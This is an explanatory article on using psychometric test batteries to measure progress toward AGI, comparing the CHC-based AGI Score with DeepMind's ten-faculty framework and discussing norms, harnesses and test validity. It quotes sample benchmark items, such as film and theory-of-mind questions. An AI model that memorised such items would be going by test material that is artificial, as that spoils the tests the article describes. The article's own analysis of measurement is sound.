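# Cognitive test batteries as measures of artificial general intelligence, and how optimising for them undermines them

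## How psychologists measure intelligence, and why AI researchers borrowed the method

A cognitive test battery is a set of tests, each aimed at one mental ability, that a psychologist gives together to get a profile of a person's abilities or an overall score such as an IQ. Several research groups have proposed using batteries like these to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of human cognitive abilities. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) scored OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, at 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, at 57%, with 100% meaning that an AI matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

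Whether GPT-5's score of 57% means it is 57% of the way to AGI depends on where the list of abilities came from, which people the machine has to match, and how the points add up. It also depends on whether a task that measures memory or reasoning in a person measures the same thing in a language model. Psychologists have argued over the human versions of these questions for more than a century, and the AI proposals use much of their vocabulary.

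### Items, subtests and norms

Nobody can observe intelligence directly. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, describe it as a construct, something that researchers infer from patterns in what people do. Intelligence tests are made up of items, which are single questions with answers that experts agree on. Items of one kind make up a subtest. In a digit-span subtest, for example, the examiner reads out longer and longer strings of digits for the person to repeat, until the person fails. A typical adult manages about seven digits. A battery such as the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS) combines ten or more subtests, covering areas such as vocabulary, visual puzzles, memory span and speed. Everyone gets the same instructions and procedure so that their results can be compared, and the problems should be new to everyone who takes the test.

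Suppose a woman solves 18 of 26 pattern puzzles. That is 69%, and nobody can tell from it whether she did well, because the people who wrote the puzzles could have made them as easy or as hard as they liked. To give the 18 a meaning, the test's publisher needs a norm: the results of a large sample of people who resemble the population in age, education and so on. If people of her age average 15 puzzles, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 3, she is one standard deviation above the mean. The IQ scale sets the mean at 100 and the standard deviation at 15:

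$$IQ = 100 + 15 \times \frac{\text{raw score} - \text{norm mean}}{\text{norm standard deviation}}$$

So her 18 puzzles correspond to 115, better than about 84% of her age group. Against a group that averages 20 with a standard deviation of 2, the same 18 puzzles correspond to 85, better than about 16%. (Real batteries convert each subtest separately and put only the combined scores on the IQ scale.)

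An IQ score ranks a person against a sample of other people. The scale has no true zero, so an IQ of 140 is not twice an IQ of 70, and an IQ cannot be converted into a percentage of human intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI Score instead adds up points for tasks solved, with up to 10% for each of ten abilities, and does not rank the machine against a sample of people.

Scores also have to be repeatable, a property psychologists call reliability. The English psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence* (1904), compared schoolboys' marks on different examination papers in the same subject and found an average correlation of 0.86. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. For whole examinations the correlation rose to 0.95, because chance errors cancel out over more questions, which is why a subtest has many items.

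Unreliable tests also hide real relationships. Spearman's remedy was to divide the observed correlation between two measures by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. To check the formula he had a man and a woman fire at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The man's hits correlated 0.52 with the woman's. The man's own rounds correlated 0.74 with one another, and the woman's 0.36. Then

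$$\frac{0.52}{\sqrt{0.74 \times 0.36}} \approx 1.00$$

which is the right answer, since both had aimed at the same bands.

A perfectly repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after, and practice can reduce it. Gignac and Szodorai describe two college students who practised digit span for about 250 hours and reached spans of 68 and 82 digits. One of them later reached 106. Other researchers found that training on digits did not improve even people's span for letters, so the students' general memory had not grown tenfold. They had learned a skill with digits, and their scores no longer measured what digit span measures in an unpractised adult.

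Psychologists look for evidence of a test's validity in how people solve its items and in how the scores relate to outside criteria such as later grades. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a paper on AI evaluation, points out that strong evidence of one kind does not guarantee evidence of the other.

### The general factor and the CHC hierarchy

Spearman's paper also contains the finding that justifies adding up subtest scores. He took examination rankings from a preparatory school that trained boys for Harrow and adjusted them for age. He then compared them with a measure of how finely each boy could tell two tones apart and a ranking of musical talent, and found that all the correlations were positive.

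| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

Spearman concluded that dissimilar kinds of intellectual work are all "variously saturated with some common fundamental Function", with something specific to each on top. In modern notation, a person's standardised score on test *i* is

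$$x_i = \lambda_i g + s_i$$

where *g* is the person's level on the general factor, λ (the loading) is how strongly the test depends on it, and *s* is everything peculiar to that test, including error. If the peculiar parts are unrelated, two tests correlate by the product of their loadings: 0.9 and 0.7 give 0.63. This would account for the regular way the numbers shrink across the table. A subject with a high loading, like Classics, correlates better with everything.

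The school had only 33 usable boys, and Spearman kept just the 22 who took music lessons for the comparisons with pitch. He wrote that the law needed a "much vaster corroborative basis", which later researchers provided. According to Gignac and Szodorai, the average correlation between tests in modern batteries is about 0.45 to 0.50. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between people, typically accounts for 40 to 60% of that variation. This is consistent with the average correlation. If *k* tests all correlate by *r*, the first component's share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*, so ten tests at 0.45 give about 50%.

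So *g* leaves a good deal unexplained, and some of what remains has a structure. Spearman found a sign of this when he calculated that what two Latin exercises had in common correlated only 0.86 with what two French exercises had in common. The exercises in each language therefore also shared something specific to that language. Raymond Cattell later separated fluid reasoning, which is used for new problems, from crystallised knowledge. In 1993 John Carroll published a huge survey of factor analyses and arranged the results in three levels, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning, short-term memory and processing speed in the middle, and narrow abilities such as memory span at the bottom. Kevin McGrew, who is also a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, merged this with the work of Cattell and John Horn into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. *A minimal dynamical model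 of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts more than 80 narrow abilities in the theory. Since about 2000, publishers have designed almost all the major individually administered intelligence tests around CHC.

An intelligence test that takes an hour or two can predict outcomes outside the test. Differences in general intelligence statistically account for roughly 30 to 40% of the variation in school grades, and Krakauer lists job performance, educational attainment and health among the outcomes that *g* predicts. A battery doesn't have to sample everything a job requires, because abilities vary together in people, and somebody who does well on the dozen things in the battery will probably do well on many of the things left out. But this is an inference about a population, and it is only as good as the correlations between abilities in that population.

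*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) tested AI models that accept images as well as text on adapted WAIS subtests. They scored at or above the 98th percentile on verbal comprehension and working memory, but below the 1st percentile on perceptual reasoning. Such a profile would be extraordinarily rare in a person, and the average of those scores would be a poor guide to what the models can do.

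### What psychologists dispute

Psychologists agree far more about the correlations between test scores than about what causes them. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical summary of test scores, from psychological *g*, a real capacity that makes the scores correlate. A psychologist can accept the first while denying that the second exists.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 how the pattern could arise with no common cause. Suppose the mind contains many small independent processes, each adding equally to performance, and every test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests will then share about half their processes by chance, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5, close to what psychologists observe. (Tests that draw on fractions *p* and *q* of the pool correlate at √(*pq*).) Process overlap theory, from Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway, is a related but more specific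 idea, in which different tests draw on some of the same processes, especially those that control attention. In the mutualism theory of Han van der Maas and colleagues, abilities start out separate and help one another grow during development.

Defenders of *g* reply that independently built batteries yield general factors that correlate above 0.95. This makes it hard to dismiss *g* as an accident of which tests researchers chose. The evidence is weaker against Thomson's account, since two large random draws from the same pool would also agree. Even Arthur Jensen, one of the main defenders of *g*, thought it was a mistake to call *g* a psychological process. He held that *g* exists in the differences between people, so nobody could find it by examining one person. By the same reasoning, nobody can find *g* in the scores of a single AI model.

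Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom argued in 2019 that CHC combines two conflicting theories (Carroll kept *g*, Horn rejected it), and that scores for the broad abilities add little to predictions once *g* is accounted for. Others object that CHC makes few testable predictions and relies too heavily on one family of tests, the Woodcock-Johnson. Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC the "most empirically validated" model of human intelligence and refer readers elsewhere for its limitations. But if Canivez and Youngstrom are right, a battery that reports ten broad abilities separately relies on one of the less well-supported parts of CHC.

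### From benchmarks to batteries

AI researchers already had many tests, called benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. HumanEval consists of programming problems, HellaSwag of everyday situations to complete, and MMLU of exam questions from dozens of subjects. Researchers usually report the percentage of problems a model gets right. Psychologists would call this a raw score, and there is often no norm to compare it with.

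Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Krakauer shows the best models passing 90% on one benchmark after another, after which their scores are too close together to distinguish them. A high score also doesn't reliably carry over to similar tasks. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), an account of a workshop on AI measurement, gives the example of a system that solves complex differential equations but might still answer that 2.11 is greater than 2.9. Angelina Wang, one of the organisers, said that benchmarks do well at testing specific tasks and knowledge, "but not underlying traits and capabilities". Gignac and Szodorai similarly argue that psychologists count a bar exam result as achievement rather than intelligence because people study for the exam, and that developers often train AI systems on the content of the tests.

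A battery should cover a broad range of abilities, because its designers start from a list and have to include the unglamorous ones. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. But a list of human abilities may not be the right one for AI. Olawale Salaudeen, a co-author of the AGI Score, said at the Stanford workshop he helped run that AI models may well have "a very different set of behavior-explaining traits than humans".

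The idea of giving machines psychologists' tests is older than language models. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) surveyed the tests then on offer, from Alan Turing's imitation game to text compression. One was "Psychometric AI", whose proponents, Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski, counted an agent as intelligent if and only if it excelled at all validated tests of human intelligence. Legg and Hutter objected that using such tests means assuming the test-taker is more than a collection of special-purpose programs for IQ questions. That assumption is safe for people, but a machine could be exactly such a collection and get a respectable IQ while being next to useless at anything else.

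Legg and Hutter's own alternative dispensed with humans altogether:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

Here *V* is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, *E* is the set of all computable environments, and *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes an environment, so simpler environments count for more. The definition needs no norm sample or list of abilities. Nobody can compute *K*, so a practical test would need a substitute for it.

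Later proposals again measured machines against people. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rated systems by performance (how they compare with skilled adults on a task) and generality (the range of tasks on which they reach that standard). "Competent AGI" requires at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and "Expert" the 90th. They placed the chatbots of September 2023 one level below "Competent", at "Emerging", but called their placements approximate because a firm classification would need a standardised benchmark of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues supplied a list of tasks in 2025, based on CHC. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind responded in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) with their own list of ten faculties and a profile of scores instead of a total. Legg, who in 2007 had thought human IQ tests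 inadequate for machines, co-authored both the 2023 and the 2026 papers. The 2026 proposal keeps the comparison with a human sample but calls for private tasks, so that developers cannot train systems on them.

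## Choosing the abilities and writing the tasks

The AGI Score and Google DeepMind's framework both start from human psychology and list ten abilities, but the lists only partly overlap. If a model solves hard equations but forgets every conversation, its score will depend on how many of the ten abilities concern memory and what the examiners count as remembering.

### The ten abilities of the AGI Score

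Hendrycks and colleagues compare a machine with a single well-educated adult, not with the combined knowledge of educated people. They leave out the specialised know-how that employers pay for, and they warn that the score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate. They also leave out physical abilities, so the only motor task is moving a virtual mouse. Each ability corresponds to one or more of the broad abilities in CHC theory. Speed, for example, combines processing speed, reaction and decision speed, and psychomotor speed, which CHC treats as separate abilities.

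Hendrycks and colleagues split the ten points for each ability among narrower abilities worth between one and six points.

| Ability | Narrower abilities and their points | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Commonsense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Reading comprehension 3, writing 3, English usage 3, letters and words 1 | 6 | 10 |
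| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Induction 4, deduction 2, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Visual 4, textual 2, auditory 2, cross-modal 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, stories and events 3, verbatim recall 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding hallucinations 4 | 4 | 4 |
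| Visual processing | Perception 4, generating images and video 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition 4, voice 3, speech sounds 1, rhythm 1, musical judgement 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Ten quick tasks, such as reading, arithmetic and reacting to a signal, 1 each | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Theory of mind means working out what other people believe or want. A hallucination is a false statement that a model makes up and presents as fact.

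In people, scores on reasoning puzzles strongly predict scores on other cognitive tests. Hendrycks and colleagues kept on-the-spot reasoning at ten points rather than giving it more weight, because the same correlation need not hold for AI systems.

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. Twelve of those points come from vision, hearing and the working-memory tasks that use images or sound, on all of which GPT-4 scored zero. Another 13 come from mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning. Scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve, and these account for 23 of the 43 points that GPT-5 still lacked. Neither model earned any of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, which a model earns only if it gives false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in a factual quiz, without searching the web.

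These results describe models from 2023 and 2025. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed no other model on their project page, although OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had been available since March. The 57% is therefore a historical figure, not a score for the AI systems people use in late 2026.

### Tasks and pass marks

For the AGI Score, Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks, give examples and in many cases name a pass mark, but they do not set a fixed exam. Graders can use the best tests available at the time.

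The point for adaptation depends on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists use to measure flexible thinking. The person taking it sorts cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which rule applies, and learns only whether each choice was right. Once they have found the rule, it changes without warning. A model must make fewer than 15 errors to earn the point, and neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 earned it.

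For induction, the examiners use two private sets of Raven's Progressive Matrices, which are grids of patterns with one piece missing. They present the puzzles once as pictures and once as verbal descriptions. In each format, a model gets one point for beating half of a human population and two for reaching the 90th percentile. GPT-5 got two of the four points. Roughly nine in ten people would also miss full marks under this rule, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" individual, not just anyone with a college degree.

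The tests of long-term storage are closer to ordinary life. An examiner might introduce the model to several made-up people, each with a name, a job and a hobby. After 48 hours' worth of other experiences, the examiner opens a new session and asks who the botanist was. Other questions are about a limerick, the plot of a short story, or the topic of yesterday's conversation. The model has to answer without outside tools.

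Visual reasoning includes mental rotation (picking out the shape that matches another one after a turn), folding a flat pattern into a cube, and reading charts. A model gets the two points only if it passes every test, which includes scoring more than 80% on each of five benchmarks, one of which consists entirely of clock faces. A model that failed only at telling the time would score zero, so GPT-5's zero for visual reasoning doesn't show that it couldn't rotate shapes.

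The science tests are Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American secondary-school students take for college credit. A model needs the top grade in only two of physics, chemistry and biology, so it can get full marks without answering any biology questions correctly. The pass marks for theory of mind are measured human accuracy on two benchmarks (87.5% and 85.4%), but the pass mark for planning is 90% on two others, a round figure given without a human result for comparison.

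Because the tasks are open-ended, graders can replace a benchmark that becomes too easy, but different graders can also give the same model different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and suggest that readers decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. That may be good enough for a rough description of one model, but it is a weak basis for a trend, since a rise from 57% to 65% could come from a change of grader.

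### Questions a model can answer without watching the film

A model earns one point for visual working memory if it can watch a film of up to three hours and answer basic questions about it. The sample questions are about well-known films. One is whether a certain dwarf in *Avengers: Infinity War* was taller than two of the other characters, and another is who took credit for levitating a character in *Wicked*.

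A user of the forum LessWrong, discussing the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, reported giving the four film questions to the language model DeepSeek without the films or web search. DeepSeek answered the *Avengers* question correctly in two of three attempts and failed the *Wicked* question each time. Its first answer to the *Star Wars* question was based on the wrong film in the series, but it answered correctly once the user specified the film. For the last question, about a frightening scene in *The Adventures of Mark Twain*, DeepSeek correctly named Satan as the main character but misidentified the squashed cow as a cat.

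This was an informal trial with one model and four questions, and the results were mixed. But a language model could get such questions right because people have written at length about popular films, and it has been trained on much of that writing. Some of the questions are also easy to guess. The user pointed out that the one about the dwarf can be answered without even knowing the film's title. A correct answer may therefore come from general knowledge, which the battery tests separately for ten points.

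Hendrycks and colleagues give a model no point if it cannot process the film. This rule excludes a model that handles only text, but not one that accepts the film and then answers from what it has read about it. They also say that getting the sample questions right does not prove that a model can do the task in general, so a careful grader would need other questions. The obvious precaution is to ask every question once without the film and discard the ones that models get right. Using a recording that nobody has written about would be better still.

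### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues thought that earlier proposals, including the AGI Score, did not cover all of human cognition and lacked solid comparisons with people. Their list of cognitive faculties draws on laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of the mind. It has eight basic faculties and two composite ones, which require several of the basic ones at once.

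| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Sight, hearing and text, from detecting an edge to following a scene |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements, computer actions and internal thoughts |
| Attention | Concentrating on a goal, ignoring distractions, noticing unexpected changes |
| Learning | Forming concepts, and learning from association, reward, observation, practice or language |
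| Memory | Keeping facts, events, skills and intentions, and discarding what is out of date |
| Reasoning | Deduction, induction, finding the best explanation, analogy, calculation |
| Metacognition | Knowing one's own limits, judging how likely an answer is to be right, correcting errors |
| Executive functions | Setting goals, planning, suppressing habits, switching tasks, working memory |
| Problem solving (composite) | New patterns, mathematics, algorithms, everyday situations, scientific discovery |
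| Social cognition (composite) | Reading social cues, theory of mind, cooperation, negotiation, persuasion, deception |

Burnell and colleagues want to test what a system can do, not how it does it. They take this distinction from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. AI architectures change quickly, and a test that assumed one mechanism would penalise systems that work differently.

Memory shows the difference this makes. Much of the research on human memory distinguishes short-term from long-term stores, but Burnell and colleagues think this division may be a feature of the brain rather than of memory in general. They would measure how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately, and would normally test the whole system with its built-in tools. Suppose a chatbot saves notes on each conversation in a file and consults them the next day. An examiner following their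 approach could give it a good score for memory if it remembers as well as a person does. Hendrycks and colleagues would regard this as a "capability contortion", their term for using a strength to hide a weakness, and might give the chatbot zero for storage.

It is hard to define an ability strictly by what a system does. Burnell and colleagues define reasoning as drawing valid conclusions, but add that automatic pattern matching typically doesn't count. Two systems can reach the same correct conclusion, one by pattern matching and the other by logic, and an examiner who sees only the answers cannot tell them apart. Choosing tasks carefully is their best protection against this problem. They recommend using tasks that isolate one faculty, keeping the items private, and testing each faculty in several formats, such as multiple choice and open answers, because quirks of a format can raise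 or lower scores. They also want a wide range of difficulty, including tasks that people find easy and AI systems find hard.

People read with their eyes or fingers, whereas a language model receives text directly, already divided into short pieces called tokens. Burnell and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of perception that people don't have. They suggest requiring an AGI to understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on the page.

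Unlike the AGI Score, the proposal did not include a set of tasks or results for real models. Its example profiles describe three hypothetical systems.

### Where the lists differ

Speed is worth 10% of the AGI Score, but Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list of faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They agree that it matters and want examiners to record it across all the tasks. On the AGI Score, a company could gain points by running the same model on faster chips.

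Metacognition is one of DeepMind's ten faculties but has no heading in the AGI Score. The closest equivalent there is the hallucination test, since a model can do well on it by admitting when it does not know. DeepMind's category is wider and includes calibration, which means, for example, that about 80% of the answers a system gives with 80% confidence should be right. Attention has no heading in the AGI Score either, although a model would need something like it to find Waldo in a crowd, one of the sample tasks for visual scanning.

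Social cognition is less of a gap in the AGI Score than it looks. Hendrycks and colleagues say they test interpersonal skills in several places, with empathy under commonsense, facial expressions under visual perception, and theory of mind under reasoning. In one question, the model must say whether a shopper who picks up a can of Pringles knows that the chips inside are mouldy. A model can answer that without being any good at dealing with people, and the AGI Score has no task in which it must cooperate or negotiate with someone. DeepMind's list includes cooperation and negotiation, along with persuasion and deception, which Burnell and colleagues note could be harmful.

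The AGI Score also splits generation up instead of treating it as a single ability. It gives ten points for producing things, spread across four places: three for writing, three for images and video, three for voice and one for using a mouse. DeepMind's generation category also covers controlling a body or robot. It leaves out making images, because Burnell and colleagues count that among the abilities AI systems have and people lack. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that generating an image is not directly comparable to anything people do unaided, but include it as a sign of imagination.

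Programming may be the largest difference between DeepMind's list and the AGI Score for anyone following AI in 2026. DeepMind's list covers understanding code, writing it and solving problems with algorithms. The AGI Score has no programming task, so a model could become far better at programming without scoring any higher.

Both lists omit touch and smell for now. Burnell and colleagues say these could be useful in cooking or manufacturing, but do not break them down into abilities. Neither group scores a system's propensities (what it tends to do rather than what it can do), such as how readily it takes risks. Neither list has a separate category for creativity. Burnell and colleagues consider it too subjective to isolate, while the AGI Score has fluency tasks that come close to testing it, such as listing as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute.

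### The competition to write the missing tests

A list of faculties is of little use without tests for them. DeepMind already had good benchmarks to choose from for problem solving, perception and world knowledge. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues announced a competition, run with the data-science platform Kaggle, to write tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The $200,000 in prize money was split evenly between $10,000 prizes for the two best entries on each faculty and four grand prizes of $25,000. Entrants could submit tests from 17 March to 16 April.

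The organisers announced the results on 1 June. According to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, one of the grand prizes went to Eros GenAI for GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, another winner describes entering a metacognition test and an executive functions test with a partner, and winning a track prize for the second.

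The title of the nocode.tech article refers to a complaint by users of the forum Hacker News, who thought an AI had written one of the winning entries. The article is an opinion piece that repeats the complaint without examining the entry. Even if the users were right, the test could still be good, but somebody would have to check whether its items measure the intended faculty.

That check is difficult even for a carefully built test. One entrant, in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), measured executive functions by having models assign employees to shifts. A program generates the problems, so there is no limit to the supply of new ones, and optimisation software calculates the best possible schedule. The entrant can therefore grade each answer from 0 to 100 instead of marking it right or wrong. The problems range from 105 shift slots to 3,360. Averaged over all the models, scores fell from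 81.5 on small problems to 58.3 on medium ones and 28.6 on large ones. These were the top four:

| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 | 71.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 | 63.1 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has the lowest average of the four models but the second-best score on large problems, where GPT-5.4 comes last. Which model plans better therefore depends on the size of the problem, and the average depends on how many problems of each size the entrant chose to include. The test may also measure more than planning, though the entrant believes it isolates planning from general reasoning. A model with 3,360 slots to fill has to keep track of a very long input and write a very long answer, and it could fail at either while planning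 well. The scores also don't compare the models with people, and most people would want a computer to make a schedule of that size.

### Whether human abilities are the right list

Some tasks are narrower than general human ability. The AGI Score has three points for English usage, and its sample questions cover English rhymes, American presidents and the song "White Christmas". A well-educated adult from Chengdu could fail these without being less intelligent than one from Chicago. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral, and suggest that other researchers adapt them. They also describe their weights as one of many reasonable choices and advise reporting all ten scores along with the total.

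Translation would not help if the human list fits machines poorly. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition will turn out to be irrelevant to AI, and they are certain that AI systems will develop abilities that don't fit their list. Some systems can already perceive their surroundings with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Burnell and colleagues therefore present the list as a starting point and plan to include abilities that people don't have in later versions.

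A more serious objection is that a system could be generally intelligent and still fail. An AI might be able to do anything an educated adult can do at a computer, yet consist of four programs, each useless alone, that exchange messages and keep their memories in a shared database. If an examiner decides that the database is an outside tool and switches it off, the AI gets zero for long-term storage and cannot reach 100%. A perfect score might then be sufficient for AGI but not necessary. The examiner has to decide which parts count as the AI and which as its tools, and is likely to be guided by the human case, in which a mind and its memories are in one body.

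It is also unclear which workarounds should count against a system. Hendrycks and colleagues object to a model that uses web search to make up for unreliable recall. But they tested GPT-5 in a mode that lets it write out intermediate steps before answering. This could equally be called a workaround that uses skill with language to make up for weak logic.

They argue against workarounds mainly on practical grounds. Feeding a model everything it has seen so far takes a lot of computation, can overload its attention, and in their view fails when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated context. Web search cannot supply a memory of private conversations. These are good reasons to expect a system with makeshift memory to fail at long tasks, but an examiner could test this prediction by giving the system a job that lasts three weeks. If it did the job as well as a person with a good memory,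 there would be little reason to give it zero.

How much the objection matters depends on what someone wants to know. If AGI means an AI with the range of human abilities, then a list of human abilities is the right place to start, and a machine with other strengths isn't AGI. The list is less suitable for judging whether an AI is dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen, run sophisticated cyberattacks or carry out AI research without human help, and they say such systems could arrive before AGI. A model could have any of these abilities and still score zero for rhythm, musical judgement and remembering what it was told the day before.

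## Running the tests: what counts as the system, and which people to compare it with

An examiner must first decide what software is taking the test and which people's results to compare it with. A language model takes in text, images or sound and produces an output. The software around it, which developers call a harness or scaffold, writes its instructions, connects it to tools such as web search, stores notes for it and passes on its output. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test the model with little of this help, while Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system.

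### The same model in different harnesses

Hendrycks and colleagues test long-term memory storage by asking questions in a new session with external tools off, and GPT-5's score of zero depends on that rule. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay the same between conversations, so nothing carries over without outside help. Hendrycks and colleagues would accept an added module that keeps adjusting the weights as the model gains experience, but not a "capability contortion" such as a very long input that repeats everything the model has seen. They turn web search off for common sense and the hallucination test and on for current affairs, presumably because a model could not have learned last week's news in training.

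Burnell and colleagues think that testing the model alone will become impractical, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the model may not be separable from the rest of the system. They also think such a test would be a poor guide to the product people use, and they point out that the human brain has modules too. But they concede that under their approach a model's intelligence depends on the harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

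The choice of harness can change a score substantially. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). That 9.5-point difference is larger than the gains of 2 to 4 points that papers often present as meaningful advances. On the games of ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

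Whether this matters depends on what someone wants to conclude. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 attempts at tasks from 22 benchmarks. They calculated how reliably a test ranks models as

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_a}}$$

Here σ²_M is the variation between models that persists across tasks and harnesses. The next two terms measure the variation that arises because some models suit particular tasks (σ²_IM) or particular harnesses (σ²_MA), and σ²_e is the remaining variation. The test has *n*_i tasks and *n*_a harnesses. Adding tasks shrinks every source of error except σ²_MA/*n*_a. If σ²_M is 1 and σ²_MA is 0.5, a test with one harness cannot have a reliability above 1/1.5, or 0.67, however many tasks it has. With four harnesses,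 the limit rises to 0.89.

Hardy and colleagues found that rankings of complete systems, each a model in a fixed harness, had reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994, while rankings of the underlying models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. They estimate that even an infinite supply of similar tasks would add at most 0.097 to the reliability of the model rankings. A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide to which product to buy even when it doesn't reliably show which model is better. Their results also support using batteries, because spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability of a ranking across varied tasks from 0.44 to 0.75.

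### A history question with and without web search

One of the sample questions for the AGI Score asks for the main goals of the Congress of Vienna in 1815. A model might remember that the great powers wanted to restore a balance of power after Napoleon, or it might search the web and summarise an encyclopedia article. The two answers could be identical.

Suppose an examiner asks 100 questions like this one, with these invented results:

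| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 70 | 96 |
| Average person | 45 | 90 |

The left-hand column shows that the model remembers much more history than the average person, and the right-hand column shows that it is slightly better at looking things up. Comparing the model's 96 with the person's 45 mostly measures who had access to a search engine. Burnell and colleagues therefore want examiners, at the very least, to give people the same tools as the AI. That makes the comparison fair, but the right-hand column still doesn't test either the model's memory or the person's. They acknowledge this problem and leave it to be settled test by test.

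### Is written reasoning a workaround too?

Hendrycks and colleagues treat web search as a workaround for poor memory but let GPT-5 write out intermediate steps before some of its answers. It is hard to find a principle that rules out search but allows written steps. Cost can't be the principle, because training a model is also expensive and testers don't deduct points for that. A rule that only abilities stored in the weights count would exclude written steps too, because they are text that the model produces and then reads back. Burnell and colleagues give a clearer answer by counting whatever comes built in, but a company could then raise its model's score for historical knowledge by bundling a search engine with it.

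A more defensible rule is to ban whatever does the job that the test is supposed to measure. A search engine does the remembering in a history test, so the examiner should switch it off, but it could stay on in a test of planning where the model needs train times. Written steps are themselves a kind of reasoning, so they can stay in a reasoning test. In a test of memory span they would be like giving a person a pencil and paper. (Language models have something like this advantage anyway, since the list they have to repeat is still in their input when they answer. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text.)

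Even this rule doesn't settle whether a chatbot's file of notes is part of the system or a tool. The practical answer is to publish the score with and without the disputed part, as ARC Prize now does with its two harnesses. The difference shows how much the part contributes, and readers can use whichever score fits their view of what counts as the system.

### Which people

Burnell and colleagues propose comparing the AI with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of finishing high school in the United States. They want a wide range of people who also have the knowledge and abilities that usually develop through schooling. Participants get the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools as the AI. The examiner then calculates the percentage of the sample that the AI outperforms on each faculty.

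On this scheme a system could be above the median on all ten faculties, a standard most people would not meet. If the ten scores are normally distributed and each pair correlates at 0.5, about the figure for human intelligence tests, only one person in 11 is above the median on all ten.

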